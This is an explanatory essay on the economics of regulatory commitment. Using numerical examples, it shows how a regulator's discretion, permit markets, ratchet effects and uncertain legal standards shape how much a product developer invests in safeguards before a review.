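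A more dangerous product makes the threat to block it more credible, but this may not help much. If the harm without safeguards were 120, the regulator that counts profit would block the product at any safeguard level below s=1/6. The developer would choose exactly that level, at a cost of 2.2. The product's net value to society before the cost of safeguards would then be zero, so society would end up 2.2 worse off than if the product had never existed.

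The power to order repairs gives the regulator a milder threat, which it is more willing to carry out. Suppose the harm is again 100, the developer pays for repairs, and each step of safeguards costs 50% more after the review than before it. A regulator that counts profit will order repairs up to s≈0.42, the level at which the public agency stopped when it did the work itself. The developer therefore does that much early, at a cost of 13.9 instead of the 20.8 it would pay later. Total welfare is 27.8. The developer stops early work at the level where late work would stop being worthwhile, which would be 0.31 if late work cost twice as much as early work and 0.625 if the two cost the same.

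Real regulators have been unable to carry out such threats. Dijkstra (2002), in *Time Consistency and Investment Incentives in Environmental Policy*, describes how the Dutch government gave Schiphol airport an annual noise quota in the 1990s. The airport scheduled so many flights that it used up the quota by October. Enforcing the limit would have meant closing the airport for the rest of the year, and the government tolerated the violation.

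Until March 1993, Dutch law also let a firm start building a plant before it had its environmental licence. Before construction, officials would have weighed its cost against the plant's benefits. If they decided after the firm had spent the money, a refusal would waste it. Parliament removed the problem by requiring the authorities to coordinate the building and environmental licences.

### Where the argument comes from

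The storm example illustrates a more general argument, which Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, put into algebra. Let x be the early decision, such as the developer's safeguards, and let p be the later policy. Society's payoff is S(x, p), and x depends on the policy that people expect, so x = X(p). A policymaker who acts at the end takes x as given and chooses p so that

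∂S/∂p = 0.

The best policy, chosen with the early decision still open, satisfies

∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂x)(dX/dp) = 0.

The extra term is the effect of the expected policy on the early decision, multiplied by the value to society of a small change in that decision. It is zero only if the developer would do the same whatever review it expected, or if a little more early safety work would not change welfare. In the first example, ordering a late repair leaves society worse off by 5, and the regulator has nothing else to weigh at the review. But if the developer had been certain that the regulator would order the repair, it would have built the safeguard early, and society would have gained 10.

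Kydland and Prescott argue that the problem arises because nothing makes future policymakers consider how their choices affect decisions made before they act. Short-sightedness is not the cause, since the policymaker in their analysis takes the whole future into account.

These arguments also do not require people to reason perfectly, only that firms can partly predict how policy will respond. Kydland and Prescott expect even governments and firms that start out ignorant to gradually reach the same poor result. A developer can come to expect waivers simply by watching a regulator grant a few.

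An important difference between their settings and a product review is that a single developer can change what the regulator will find best by submitting a product with unfinished safeguards. In most applications of the idea, as Dijkstra points out, each person is too small to affect policy. For example, a single settler cannot make the government build a dam.

### Taxes and tradeable permits

*Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (Gersbach and Glazer, 1999) is the closest formal statement of the argument that firms can exploit a regulator that will give way. Many environmental rules work only if firms first make irreversible investments that reduce the cost of complying. A firm can therefore force the regulator to drop the rule by refusing to invest. Gersbach and Glazer show that an emissions tax may not solve the problem if it is the government's only tool.

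A tax may fail to encourage early investment, even though it does not require the regulator to close anything down. An example from Breitscheidel and Gersbach shows why. Two firms sell the same good. Each earns 100, does 30 of environmental damage, and could eliminate the damage for 9 (figures multiplied by 900 for readability). Society would gain if both did so. The regulator cannot punish a firm directly for failing to invest, because it could not prove the failure in court, but it can tax polluting output. It sets the tax rate after the firms have decided whether to invest.

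With only two sellers, the price is well above the cost of production, and the firms already sell less than would be best for society. An extra unit is worth a third to a buyer, costs nothing to make and causes a tenth in damage. A tax would reduce sales, and society would lose more from the lost sales than it gained from the reduced damage, even if one firm had cleaned up and only the other had to pay. The best tax at that stage is therefore zero. Both firms foresee this, so neither spends the 9 to clean up.

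Gersbach and Glazer find that tradeable permits solve the problem. Each permit allows its holder to emit a fixed amount. With permits, there is an equilibrium in which every firm invests and the government, choosing what is best at the time, imposes the regulation. This can happen even if nobody trades a permit and the price is low. Gersbach and Glazer therefore argue that an idle permit market may be a sign that firms have cut pollution a great deal, not that the policy has failed.

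Karp (2008), in *Correct (and misleading) arguments for using market based pollution control policies*, uses a model with many small, identical firms to show why trade matters. Each firm can buy a technology that makes it cheaper to cut emissions. The regulator then sets the same emissions allowance for every firm, balancing the cost of the cuts against the damage from emissions. The more firms have invested, the cheaper the cuts and the stricter the allowance. A stricter allowance makes the technology more valuable to each firm.

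In Karp's numerical example, here multiplied by 1,000, the technology saves a firm 104 if no other firm has it and 127 if all the others do. Suppose it costs 110. Each firm will then do what it expects the others to do, so there are two stable equilibria. Society's total cost, including the damage, is 243 per firm if all invest and 250 if none do. Each firm is too small to manipulate the regulator, so none is trying to, but they can still all end up with old technology and a lenient standard. If the technology cost 120, both equilibria would still exist, but society would be better off if nobody invested, so firms could also over-invest.

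Trade in permits leaves only one equilibrium. If nobody else has invested, a firm that invests can sell the permits it no longer needs, so the technology is worth 125 to it instead of 104. That is more than the cost of 110, so some firms will invest. If everybody else has invested, a firm can buy permits cheaply, and investing would save it only 107. In equilibrium, about 86 per cent of firms invest, and Karp proves that an equilibrium of this kind is the best outcome for society. The regulator does not have to set the number of permits in advance, but firms must know when they invest that they will be allowed to trade.

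Karp also shows that the bad equilibrium disappears if firms' investment costs differ slightly and each firm knows only its own. A single equilibrium then remains even without trade, and it is almost exactly what a planner who could not use trade would choose. In the example, every firm invests if the cost is clearly below 117. The bad equilibrium therefore depends on firms knowing one another's costs very precisely, which is less likely among firms developing new products than among firms with identical factories.

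Permits also suit some harms better than others. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever factory emits it, so one firm's extra cuts can make up for another's shortfall. But extra safeguards in one product do little for people who use a different one.

### When a rival complies

If another developer complies, the regulator's threat to block a product can be credible even without a market in permits. Suppose two developers each have a product like the one in the running model and their own customers. Each can either reach the standard of 0.625 or add no safeguards. Customers are happy with either product, and safeguards are a one-off development cost. The regulator counts profit as well as the public's interests.

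If neither developer complies, the regulator gives way as before, and each earns 40. If only one complies, the regulator can block the laggard and let its customers move to the safer product. Those customers are then worth 62.5 to society instead of zero, so blocking is now the regulator's best choice. The payoffs to a developer are:

| | The other developer complies | The other developer adds nothing |
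| --- | --- | --- |
| Complies | 8.75 | 48.75 |
| Adds nothing | 0 | 40 |

Each developer does better by complying whatever the other does, so both comply, though both would earn more if neither did. This result depends on how many of a non-compliant developer's customers the compliant one can serve. If it can serve fewer than about 78 per cent of them, a developer that complies alone earns less than the 40 it would earn if neither complied. There are then two equilibria, as in Karp's model, one in which both comply and one in which neither does.

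Breitscheidel and Gersbach use this rivalry to design a tax. The regulator commits to making a polluting firm subsidize its clean competitor, but does not commit to a rate. In their example, if only one firm invested, it would earn 171 after paying for its investment and the polluter would earn nothing. The subsidy raises the clean firm's output by more than it reduces the polluter's, so a welfare-minded regulator still wants to go through with it when the time comes. As a result, both firms invest and neither pays the subsidy, though each earns 91 instead of 100. If the firms sell identical goods and undercut each other on price, neither earns enough to pay for the investment, and no self-financing scheme can make both of them invest.

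Developers that expect the regulator to give way have a reason to fall short together. If they are all behind, they can even get the rule changed, as when Congress postponed car emission standards in 1977. Breitscheidel and Gersbach also mention a "cartel of silence" among engineers, who keep governments from learning that tighter rules are feasible.

*Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) argues that banks have a similar incentive. If one bank fails, a surviving bank can buy it. If many fail at once, the survivors cannot afford them all, and a rescue may be the regulator's best remaining choice. Banks therefore gain by lending to the same industries, so that they are likely to fail together. The incentive is stronger for small banks, because a large bank can profit by staying healthy and buying a small one that fails, but a small bank can rarely buy a large one. The paper cites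 research finding that, before the debt crisis of 1982–84, regional American banks followed the decisions of 24 large ones when lending to poorer countries. That pattern fits the theory, although small banks may also copy large ones because they think the large ones know more.

### When the regulator learns something new

The assumption so far has been that the regulator learns nothing between the developer's decision and the review. If it does learn something, a response fixed in advance may be the wrong one. Dijkstra grants that this is the advantage of letting a government choose later.

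In this version of the example, the safeguard still costs 10 early and 25 late and has an average value of 20, but nobody knows its actual value until the review. It may be worth a great deal or nothing. No harm occurs before the review, and the regulator has discretion.

| Chance that the safeguard matters | Value if it does | Does the regulator order it late? | Developer's expected cost of waiting | What the developer does | Society's average gain |
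| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | never | 0 | waits | 0 |
| 0.9 | 22.2 | never | 0 | waits | 0 |
| 0.5 | 40 | if it matters | 12.5 | builds early | 10 |
| 0.25 | 80 | if it matters | 6.25 | waits | 13.75 |

A rule requiring the safeguard from the start would bring a gain of 10 in every row. Discretion does worse when the regulator has little to learn, because the safeguard's value never rises above the late cost of 25 and the regulator always gives way. At a chance of one in two, discretion does as well as the rule, because the regulator would order the repair often enough to make building early cheaper for the developer. At one in four, discretion does better, because the developer skips a safeguard that will probably be useless and adds it late if it is needed. Here the developer's choice is also best for society, because the developer pays the whole cost of waiting.

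A regulator's discretion can also deter a developer from making a product at all. Montagnes and Wolton (2017), in *Rule versus Discretion*, model a firm that must pay a sunk cost to enter a new market before anybody knows how harmful its product is. The regulator can reduce the harm, but doing so raises the firm's production costs. Here, the firm worries that the regulator will be strict.

Discretion is lighter on average than a fixed rule and attracts more entry if every possible level of harm would call for some regulation and the best amount rises more and more slowly as harm increases. But the harm may be so low that the regulator would want to encourage production, and it cannot set regulation below zero. Under discretion, it cannot promise to make up for this by regulating lightly if the harm is high. A fixed rule can be lenient on average, so it can attract more entry, and Montagnes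 and Wolton find that it is the better choice when entry is likely to be expensive.

A rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as it fixes them in advance, as the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains. In the table, suppose the regulator had committed to ordering the safeguard whenever it turned out to be worth more than 10. The developer would then build it early in the first three rows and wait in the last, and society would gain 10, 10, 10 and 13.75. To write such a rule, the regulator has to know beforehand what it might discover and how it would measure it. Discretion still has an advantage for discoveries that nobody could have described when the developer started work.

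## When a regulator's discretion leads to too much investment

A regulator that decides late can also cause a developer to invest too much. A developer that expects a review considers how its investment will affect the way the regulator treats it, and this can lead it to invest more or less.

Let c be the developer's investment, r how favourable the regulator's treatment is, and Π(c, r) the developer's profit. If the regulator has fixed r in advance, the developer invests until

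∂Π/∂c = 0.

If the regulator chooses r after seeing c, the developer invests until

∂Π/∂c + (∂Π/∂r)(dr/dc) = 0.

Better treatment raises profit, so the sign of the extra term depends on dr/dc. The developer invests more than it otherwise would if investment earns softer treatment, and less if investment brings tougher treatment. The developer that skipped a safeguard and got a waiver was in the second situation, because it got lenient treatment by investing less.

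"Too much" here means more than the developer would invest if the same treatment were fixed. This investment is also too much for society only if the fixed treatment would have led to the socially optimal amount.

### A bigger plant under a limit and under a tax

Dijkstra works this out for a polluting firm that chooses how much to invest in a plant. The investment is productive capacity, not safety work. Let B(q, c) be the firm's profit from output q before it pays for the investment c, and let D(q) be the harm to everyone else. A larger investment makes each extra unit of output more profitable, and each extra unit does more harm than the last. A planner would choose q and c so that

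∂B/∂q = D′(q) and ∂B/∂c = 1.

If the regulator fixes a limit on output in advance, the firm invests until ∂B/∂c = 1, which is the planner's condition, so the right limit leads to the right plant. A tax per unit of output fixed in advance also works. Under discretion, the regulator sets the limit Q or the tax t once the plant exists, and the firm's condition becomes

- with a limit: ∂B/∂c + (∂B/∂q)(dQ/dc) = 1
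- with a tax: ∂B/∂c − q(dt/dc) = 1

A bigger plant makes output more valuable, so a regulator that limits output and wants the best for society will loosen the limit. The firm over-invests to get that looser limit. If the same regulator uses a tax instead, it has to raise the rate, because the last unit does more harm at the higher output. The firm pays that rate on every unit, so it under-invests. If each unit did the same harm, the tax would never change and the firm would invest the right amount.

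As an example with invented numbers, suppose a firm invests in a plant of size k, which costs 0.75k². The firm's profit before that cost is (10+k)q−q², and the harm is q².

| Regulation | Plant size | Output | Firm earns | Society gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit of 3, fixed in advance | 2 | 3 | 24 | 15 |
| Limit set after the plant exists | 3.33 | 3.33 | 25 | 13.9 |
| Tax of 6, fixed in advance | 2 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
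| Tax set after the plant exists | 0.91 | 2.73 | 6.8 | 14.3 |

Dijkstra concludes that when a government cannot commit to a limit on a firm's size, the firm grows faster than the government would like, and may invest just to get a more lenient limit. His example is Schiphol airport, which had used up its noise quota by October and kept operating. The case fits the theory, but it doesn't show how large the airport would have become under a credible quota.

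Dijkstra also points out that a regulator can make the two errors offset each other by applying the limit if the plant is no bigger than the optimum and the tax if it is bigger. In the example, the firm's profit would then rise to 24 at a plant size of 2 and drop to 6 just beyond it, so the firm would stop at 2. The threat to switch is only weakly credible, because at that stage the regulator gets the same result from either instrument and has no reason to prefer the tax.

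### When discretion beats a fixed tax

Commitment is not always better than discretion, even when the regulator has nothing to learn. In Dijkstra's case, the firm either builds a plant or does not, and the regulator's only instrument is a tax. Suppose that at output q, the firm's profit on the next unit is 12−q without the plant and 18−q with it, and that unit does harm of 2q. The best output is then 4 without the plant, which requires a tax of 8, and 6 with it, which requires a tax of 12. Society gains 30 from the plant before its cost, so the firm should build it only if it costs less than 30.

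Suppose the plant costs 36. A regulator with discretion will charge a tax of 8 if there is no plant and 12 if there is one. Because of the higher tax, building would raise the firm's profit by only 10 before the cost of the plant, so the firm does not build, and society gets the best available result, 24. A regulator that has to fix a single tax in advance cannot do as well. At a tax of 8, the plant would add 42 to the firm's profit before its cost, so the firm would build it. To prevent that, the regulator has to set the tax slightly above 9, which cuts output to 3 and leaves society with 22.5.

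If the plant costs 15, the firm should build it, and a fixed tax of 12 leads it to do so. Under discretion the firm gains only 10 from building, so it doesn't build, and society loses 15. With these figures, the fixed tax is better for costs between 10 and about 27, and discretion is better for costs between about 27 and 42.

Dijkstra gives two conditions that must both hold for discretion to do better than commitment: commitment must fall short of the best outcome, and the firm must be big enough to influence the later decision. If the firm were too small to do so, the regulator could commit to whatever it would have chosen later. The fixed tax does worse only because it is the same with or without the plant. A regulator that could commit to a tax of 8 without the plant and a very high tax with it would always get the right result.

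Discretion has no such advantage with output limits. If the plant costs 36, a regulator that sets the limit after the firm builds would allow 6 units instead of 4. That raises the firm's profit by 50, so it builds the plant even though this leaves society 6 worse off.

### Growing until a refusal is too costly

The output-limit result also applies to a product review if the developer can invest in something that makes the regulator more reluctant to refuse. Having more customers is not enough on its own in the running model, because doubling their number doubles both the benefit and the harm. A regulator that considers only the public therefore still blocks anything below s=0.4.

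Suppose instead that the developer spends 5 on getting customers to rebuild their work around a trial version, so that withdrawing it would cost the public 20. The regulator will now approve any product that harms the public by no more than 20, which means any s of at least 0.2. The developer's spending on safeguards falls from 12.8 to 3.2, and it earns 31.8 instead of 27.2, but total welfare falls from 27.2 to 11.8. The developer has invested too much in making customers dependent and too little in safeguards. It would have spent up to 9.6 on creating that dependence. If both kinds of work needed the same scarce engineers, safeguards could be even weaker.

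### When the investment itself reduces harm

Safeguards are more like equipment that cleans up pollution than like a bigger plant, and the effects on investment are reversed for such equipment. *The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Environmental Policy* (Moner-Colonques and Rubio, 2015) studies a monopolist that can pay to remove some of the emissions its output causes. When the regulator sets emission limits, the firm removes too little, because removing less makes strict limits more expensive and leads the regulator to allow more emissions. When the regulator sets a tax, the firm usually removes more than it would under a fixed tax, because the regulator lowers the rate when the firm removes more.

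The table shows the solution to their model for one set of numbers. The price minus ordinary production costs is 100−q, removing w units of emissions costs w²/2, and the remaining emissions, e, cause harm of 1.5e².

| Regulation | Emissions removed | Emissions left | Society gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit or tax fixed in advance | 25 | 12.5 | 2,500 |
| Limit set after the firm invests | 17.6 | 20.6 | 2,301 |
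| Tax set after the firm invests | 30.4 | 17.4 | 2,722 |

With a tax, discretion is better than commitment, although it leaves more pollution. A monopolist sells too little, but this one invests in cleaning, which lowers the tax from 25 to about 4 and raises its sales from 37.5 units to 47.8. Buyers' gain from the extra goods outweighs the harm from the extra pollution. Moner-Colonques and Rubio find that if every unit of emissions does the same harm, the firm can no longer influence the tax, so commitment is better with either instrument.

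A regulator that reviews a product and then sets requirements is more like one that sets a limit than one that sets a tax, so the under-investment result is probably more relevant to early safeguards.

### The ratchet effect

Good performance can also count against a developer by revealing what it can do. If a regulator responds to good results by demanding more later, firms have a reason to hold back, which economists call the ratchet effect. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, applies game theory to car exhaust rules meant to force manufacturers to develop technology that did not yet exist. As Puller (2006) summarises the model in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, the regulator cannot commit to a standard and does not know how much the industry could achieve, and the manufacturers jointly choose to do too little research.

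Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, describes a 1985 version of Yao's work differently, as one of several models in which the government can enforce its regulations. Whichever description is right, being able to enforce a standard does not remove the ratchet effect, because enforcement binds the firm to today's standard and the firm worries about the next one.

Suppose the developer from the earlier example, which pays for a fifth of the harm its product does, makes two versions. There is no standard for the first. The regulator then sets and fully enforces a standard for the second, based on what it has learned about costs. Safeguards cost either 80s² or 160s², with equal probability, and only the developer knows which.

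With no regulator, a low-cost developer would choose s=0.125 for the first version and a high-cost developer would choose 0.0625. If the low-cost developer still chooses 0.125 when there is a regulator, the regulator recognises its low costs and sets the second standard at 0.625, under which the developer earns 1.25. If it copies the high-cost developer, it loses about 0.3 on the first version, but the regulator can't tell the two apart and sets a standard of about 0.42, under which the low-cost developer earns 14.4. It therefore does half as much early safety work as it would with no regulator. If the regulator had fixed the second standard before the first version, the low-cost developer would have had no reason to hide its costs.

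### Investing to hurt a rival

Puller's model changes Yao's by having the manufacturers compete instead of acting as one. The regulator announces a standard, each firm does research that makes the standard cheaper to meet, the regulator revises the standard in light of that research, and the firms then compete for customers. Research by one firm leads to a stricter standard for both. The stricter standard raises that firm's own costs, which is the ratchet effect, but it also raises its rival's costs, so a firm that can comply more cheaply than its rival may benefit overall.

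Puller solves the game numerically for one seller and for two identical sellers. The standard is the share of the harm per unit that firms must remove. The last column gives the welfare improvement as a share of the best possible improvement.

| Sellers | Regulator | Standard | Research per firm | Share of possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | commits | 0.90 | 0.12 | 98% |
| One | has discretion | 0.77 | 0 | 83% |
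| Two | commits | 0.98 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two | has discretion | 0.97 | 0.08 | 99% |

With two sellers, neither can safely hold back on research, because its rival could innovate and prompt the regulator to set a standard that the firm holding back would struggle to meet. This incentive depends on firms keeping their discoveries to themselves. If 40 per cent of each firm's technology leaks to its rival, research falls from 0.08 to 0.04, and at 80 per cent it stops.

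Firms with unequal costs can do more research under discretion than under commitment. If complying is moderately harder for one firm, the stronger one has almost no reason to do extra research, because the regulator would relax the standard to keep the market competitive. If complying is much harder for one firm, the stronger firm researches heavily, and the regulator accepts a standard that drives the weaker firm out of the market. If the gap is wider still, the regulator stops regulating. Puller warns that these results depend on the formulas and numbers used. With a tax instead of a standard, both incentives reverse, since more research lowers the tax for everyone.

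Puller's best documented case is the oil company Unocal. In 1991 it showed California's air regulator that refiners could make cleaner petrol fairly cheaply, without mentioning that it had applied for patents on the formulas. The regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with the patents, and courts later let Unocal collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed its patent. Another case is DuPont, which spent more than $400 million on substitutes for ozone-depleting gases, putting it far ahead of smaller producers, and then supported international limits on the gases. Outside analysts have inferred that DuPont wanted to harm these competitors, but a company with substitutes to sell would have supported the limits anyway.

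Regulators can strengthen this incentive by making a stricter standard more likely as more firms become able to meet it. *Considering how many firms can meet pollutant standards can spur green tech* (2020) describes a model by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and in Hong Kong in which such a rule can motivate firms to develop green technology more effectively than one that ignores how many can comply.

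A study of real products found only an incentive to hold back on efficiency. Amano and Ohashi (2018), in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, studied Japan's energy rules for televisions, which required sets sold in a future year to be roughly as efficient as the most efficient set on sale when the government fixed the target. A manufacturer could therefore tighten the rule for everybody by releasing one very efficient model. Amano and Ohashi estimated manufacturers' costs from the models they sold, then simulated what the manufacturers would have done under other rules. They found that manufacturers had generally kept efficiency down, and saw no sign that any would gain by pushing the standard up, even in parts of the market where costs differed more.

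The average set on sale reached 74.5 per cent of the target level in 2008, before the government had set the target, and 140.2 per cent in 2011. Amano and Ohashi caution that such a jump does not show that firms were introducing innovations any faster, since they may have been holding products back beforehand. Their evidence comes from one concentrated industry with fairly similar firms, where the motive Puller describes should be weakest.

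### What an investment reveals about costs

A firm can also benefit from revealing information through its investment. *Sequential Equilibrium Investment by a Regulated Firm* (Besanko and Spulber, 1992) models a regulator that sets a firm's prices after seeing how much it has invested. If the regulator knows the firm's costs, the hold-up problem leads the firm to under-invest. If only the firm knows its costs, the regulator infers them from the investment and sets the price to match, which reduces the under-investment.

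Urbiztondo (1990), in *Investment Without Regulatory Commitment*, explains why a regulator's discretion can lead to too much investment. In Besanko and Spulber's model, customers buy the same amount whatever the price. A firm with high running costs needs more equipment to keep them down, so heavy investment is a sign of high costs. Firms want the regulator to think their costs are high, so they invest more, and the least efficient firms may over-invest.

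Urbiztondo then assumes that customers respond strongly to price. A high-cost firm now charges more, sells much less and needs less equipment, so low investment becomes a sign of high costs. To convince the regulator that its costs really are high, the firm has to invest even less than it otherwise would. The figures below are the investment levels in Urbiztondo's example, where one firm's running costs are one and a half times the other's.

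| | Low-cost firm | High-cost firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator commits | 0.354 | 0.289 |
| Discretion, regulator knows the costs | 0.269 | 0.220 |
| Discretion, only the firm knows | 0.269 | 0.125 |

Private information thus reduces under-investment in one market and worsens it in the other, even though the regulator is the same and lacks commitment in both. These models are about prices, but a developer facing a product review must also consider what the regulator will infer from its investment. If the regulator takes heavy spending on early safeguards as a sign that the product is unusually dangerous, a developer with a fairly safe product has a reason to spend less. If the regulator takes it as a sign that the developer has found and fixed the problems, the developer has a reason to spend more, perhaps more than the safeguards are worth.

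## Uncertainty about what the review will demand

In most of these games the developer can work out exactly how the regulator will respond to each level of safeguards. A real developer often has to guess. It may not know where the regulator will draw the line, because the law asks for something like "reasonable" care and nobody has yet applied those words to a product like its own. Or it may know the line but doubt that the regulator will hold to it. The first kind of doubt can raise or lower early safeguards, while the second can restore investment that would be lost if the developer were certain how the regulator would respond.

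### Two pressures from an uncertain line

The standard analysis of unclear legal requirements is Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper that led to a much-cited article the following year. They study liability, where a court decides after the event how much care the law required, and a party that fell short pays damages. They assume that the party cares only about its average profit, so any effect comes from the uncertainty itself, not from a dislike of risk.

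In the notation of the running model, let H(s) be the expected harm at safeguard level s, and let h be the harm that one more unit of safeguards prevents. Let F(s) be the chance that the line turns out to lie at or below s, so that the developer passes, and let f(s) be the rate at which that chance rises as s rises. Suppose a developer that falls short pays for all the harm, which Calfee and Craswell call full damages. Its expected payment is

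[1 − F(s)] H(s).

One more unit of safeguards lowers this payment in two ways. It reduces the harm the developer will pay for if it fails, which is worth [1 − F(s)]h. It also makes failure less likely, which is worth f(s)H(s). At the socially optimal level s*, one more unit costs exactly h. The developer therefore goes beyond s* if

f(s*)H(s*) − F(s*)h > 0

and stops short of it if the expression is negative. (Calfee and Craswell measure harmful activity instead of care, so their signs run the other way.)

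The second term weakens the incentive to take care, because a developer that may escape liability anyway saves less by being careful. Earlier economists concentrated on this term and recommended raising penalties to compensate. The first term strengthens the incentive, because a little extra care can mean paying nothing instead of paying for all the harm. Lawyers who tell clients to leave a margin do so for this reason.

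In the running model, s* is 0.625, the remaining harm is 37.5 and h is 100. Suppose the line is normally distributed around 0.625 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that it falls between 0.525 and 0.725 about two times in three. The first term is then about 150 and the second is 50, so the developer would overcomply, choosing about 0.70, if the product earned enough to be worth building. With the profit of 40 used so far, the developer would lose about 6 on average and give up the product.

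The line in this example is as likely to be too strict as too lenient, and it is right on average. Calfee and Craswell show that such errors don't cancel out, contrary to what some earlier writers had supposed. If the standard deviation were above 0.30, the same developer would undercomply.

Developers of more dangerous products start to undercomply at lower levels of uncertainty. In an earlier example, two products would cause harm of 60 and 140 without safeguards, and their optimal safeguard levels were 0.375 and 0.875. If the line is centred on the optimum in each case, the first developer starts to undercomply only when the standard deviation passes 0.50, and the second when it passes 0.10. Optimal safeguards reduce the more dangerous product's harm to 17.5, so its developer loses little by falling just short of the line. Calfee and Craswell make the general point that undercompliance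 is most likely when the optimal level of care removes nearly all the risk.

### Why the kind of penalty matters

Calfee and Craswell compare full damages with incremental damages. Under incremental damages, a developer that fell short of the standard pays only for the harm it would have avoided by meeting it. At common law, courts can use the incremental rule when they know what harm would have happened anyway. If carelessness only changed the odds of an accident, they sometimes make the careless party pay for all the harm.

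The two rules lead to the same care when the developer knows the required level of care, but not when that level is uncertain. A developer that falls just short pays 37.5 under full damages and almost nothing under incremental damages. The incremental rule therefore gives it no reason to add a safety margin, so the first term disappears and only the chance of escaping damages remains. Calfee and Craswell prove that incremental damages can lead only to undercompliance. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.1, the developer would choose about 0.53 instead of 0.70.

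This changes the usual advice to divide penalties by the probability of punishment. A developer at 0.625 has an even chance of being found in violation, so the usual advice would double the damages. Under the incremental rule, doubling is correct and brings the developer to exactly 0.625. Under full damages, doubling would make the overcompliance worse, and the damages should be halved instead. Another option is to keep the incremental rule and add a fixed charge for any violation, which in this example should be about 12.5, a third of the full harm. Calculating any of these corrections requires knowing how uncertain developers are, which a court or regulator has no obvious way to measure.

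### A pass-or-fail review

A product review usually has no damages to adjust. The product passes and earns 40, or it fails and earns nothing, and the developer has spent 80s² either way. The developer pays for none of the harm, so its only reason to add safeguards is to improve its chance of passing. It adds them until

40 f(s) = 160s,

where the left side is the value of the extra chance of approval and the right side is the extra cost.

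Suppose the developer expects the approval threshold to be 0.4 on average, the point at which a regulator that considers only the public's interests becomes willing to approve. The table shows what the developer does as it becomes less sure of the threshold.

| Standard deviation of the line | Safeguards chosen | Chance of approval | Developer earns on average | Average total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
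| 0 | 0.40 | 100% | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 95% | 19.4 | 27.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 87% | 13.8 | 23.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 64% | 7.8 | 12.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 33% | 9.2 | 3.4 |

As uncertainty about the line grows, the developer at first adds safeguards, because a small margin above the expected line of 0.4 makes approval much more likely. With a standard deviation of 0.1, raising safeguards from 0.4 to 0.5 costs 7.2 and lifts the chance of approval from 50 to 84 per cent, which is worth 13.7. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the same step still costs 7.2 but lifts the chance only to 60 per cent, which is worth 3.9, so the developer does better to spend little and hope for a lenient reviewer. Safeguards peak at about 0.52 and drop below the expected line once the standard deviation passes 0.25. The developer earns slightly more with a standard deviation of 0.4 than with one of 0.2, partly because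 the regulator would then approve a product with no safeguards one time in six.

All of these levels are below the social optimum of 0.625. A developer at 0.51 does much more than it expects the regulator to require, but it still under-invests because the expected requirement is too low. A little uncertainty partly corrects for this, so welfare is slightly higher at an uncertainty of 0.05 than when the requirement is known. As uncertainty grows further, welfare falls quickly, mostly because the regulator blocks products that would have been worth having.

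Calfee and Craswell also consider adjusting the standard to allow for the uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 0.1, an average line of about 0.53 leads the developer to choose exactly 0.625, so the regulator should aim below the level it wants. With a standard deviation of 0.2, no average line leads the developer to choose 0.625, because another unit of safeguards costs 100 at that level and brings the developer only about 80 even where the chance of approval rises fastest. If the regulator sets the average line at 0.625 itself, a standard deviation of 0.04 is enough to make the product unprofitable, so the developer builds nothing, whereas it would earn 8.75 if it were certain of that line.

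### Developers that dislike risk

Calfee and Craswell show in an appendix that a risk-averse party takes more care under full damages, since care reduces the chance of a large loss. But when a regulator reviews a product before sale, spending on safeguards is itself risky, because the developer loses that money as well as its profit if the regulator blocks the product.

Suppose the developer has 50 in the bank and judges gains and losses in proportion to what it has, so that losing half its money is as bad as doubling it is good. With a standard deviation of 0.1, this caution raises its safeguards from 0.51 to about 0.54. With a standard deviation of 0.4, it lowers them from 0.23 to about 0.18, because the developer will probably fail the review and wants to lose less money if it does. With these numbers, caution strengthens whichever tendency the uncertainty had already produced. A small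 company that would go under if its product failed is more likely to behave this way than a large one with many products.

### Enforcement aimed at the worst violations

Large companies often act as if they dislike uncertainty, although their shareholders can spread the risk. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, by Baker and Raskolnikov, offers an explanation that doesn't rely on risk aversion. Regulators rarely pursue all violations equally. If they are more likely to act against a company the further it falls short, a vaguer standard makes the company worse off even when the average requirement stays the same.

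Their example is a livestock farm that must avoid being a "significant" polluter of American waters. Suppose the farm captures 50 per cent of its waste, and its chance of a penalty equals its shortfall from the requirement. If the requirement is known to be 60 per cent, the farm is 10 points short and the chance is 10 per cent. If the requirement is equally likely to be 40 or 80 per cent, the farm has an even chance of being safe or 30 points short, so the chance of a penalty is 15 per cent. The chance rises because exceeding a low requirement does not offset falling short of a high one. The same reasoning applies to fines that grow with the violation, and to a clear rule when the regulator measures compliance badly.

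Uncertainty about how often inspectors will come, or how large the fine will be, does no such damage. Baker and Raskolnikov find that a risk-neutral company, one that cares only about averages, is equally well off when the inspection rate or the fine varies more around the same average. They suggest that a government that wants to keep companies guessing should do so through inspections and fines, and keep the requirements clear.

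Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton in which three-quarters of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions said they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. This fits the theory, but saying yes did not commit the businesses to paying more tax, and Baker and Raskolnikov accept that cautious managers or a fear of bankruptcy could also explain such behaviour.

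Their results concern how well off the company is, not how much care it takes. Their farm, like a developer facing incremental damages, pays almost nothing for a slight shortfall, so it has little reason to build in a margin. A regulator that ignores slight shortfalls therefore gives up much of the extra care that an uncertain standard would otherwise produce.

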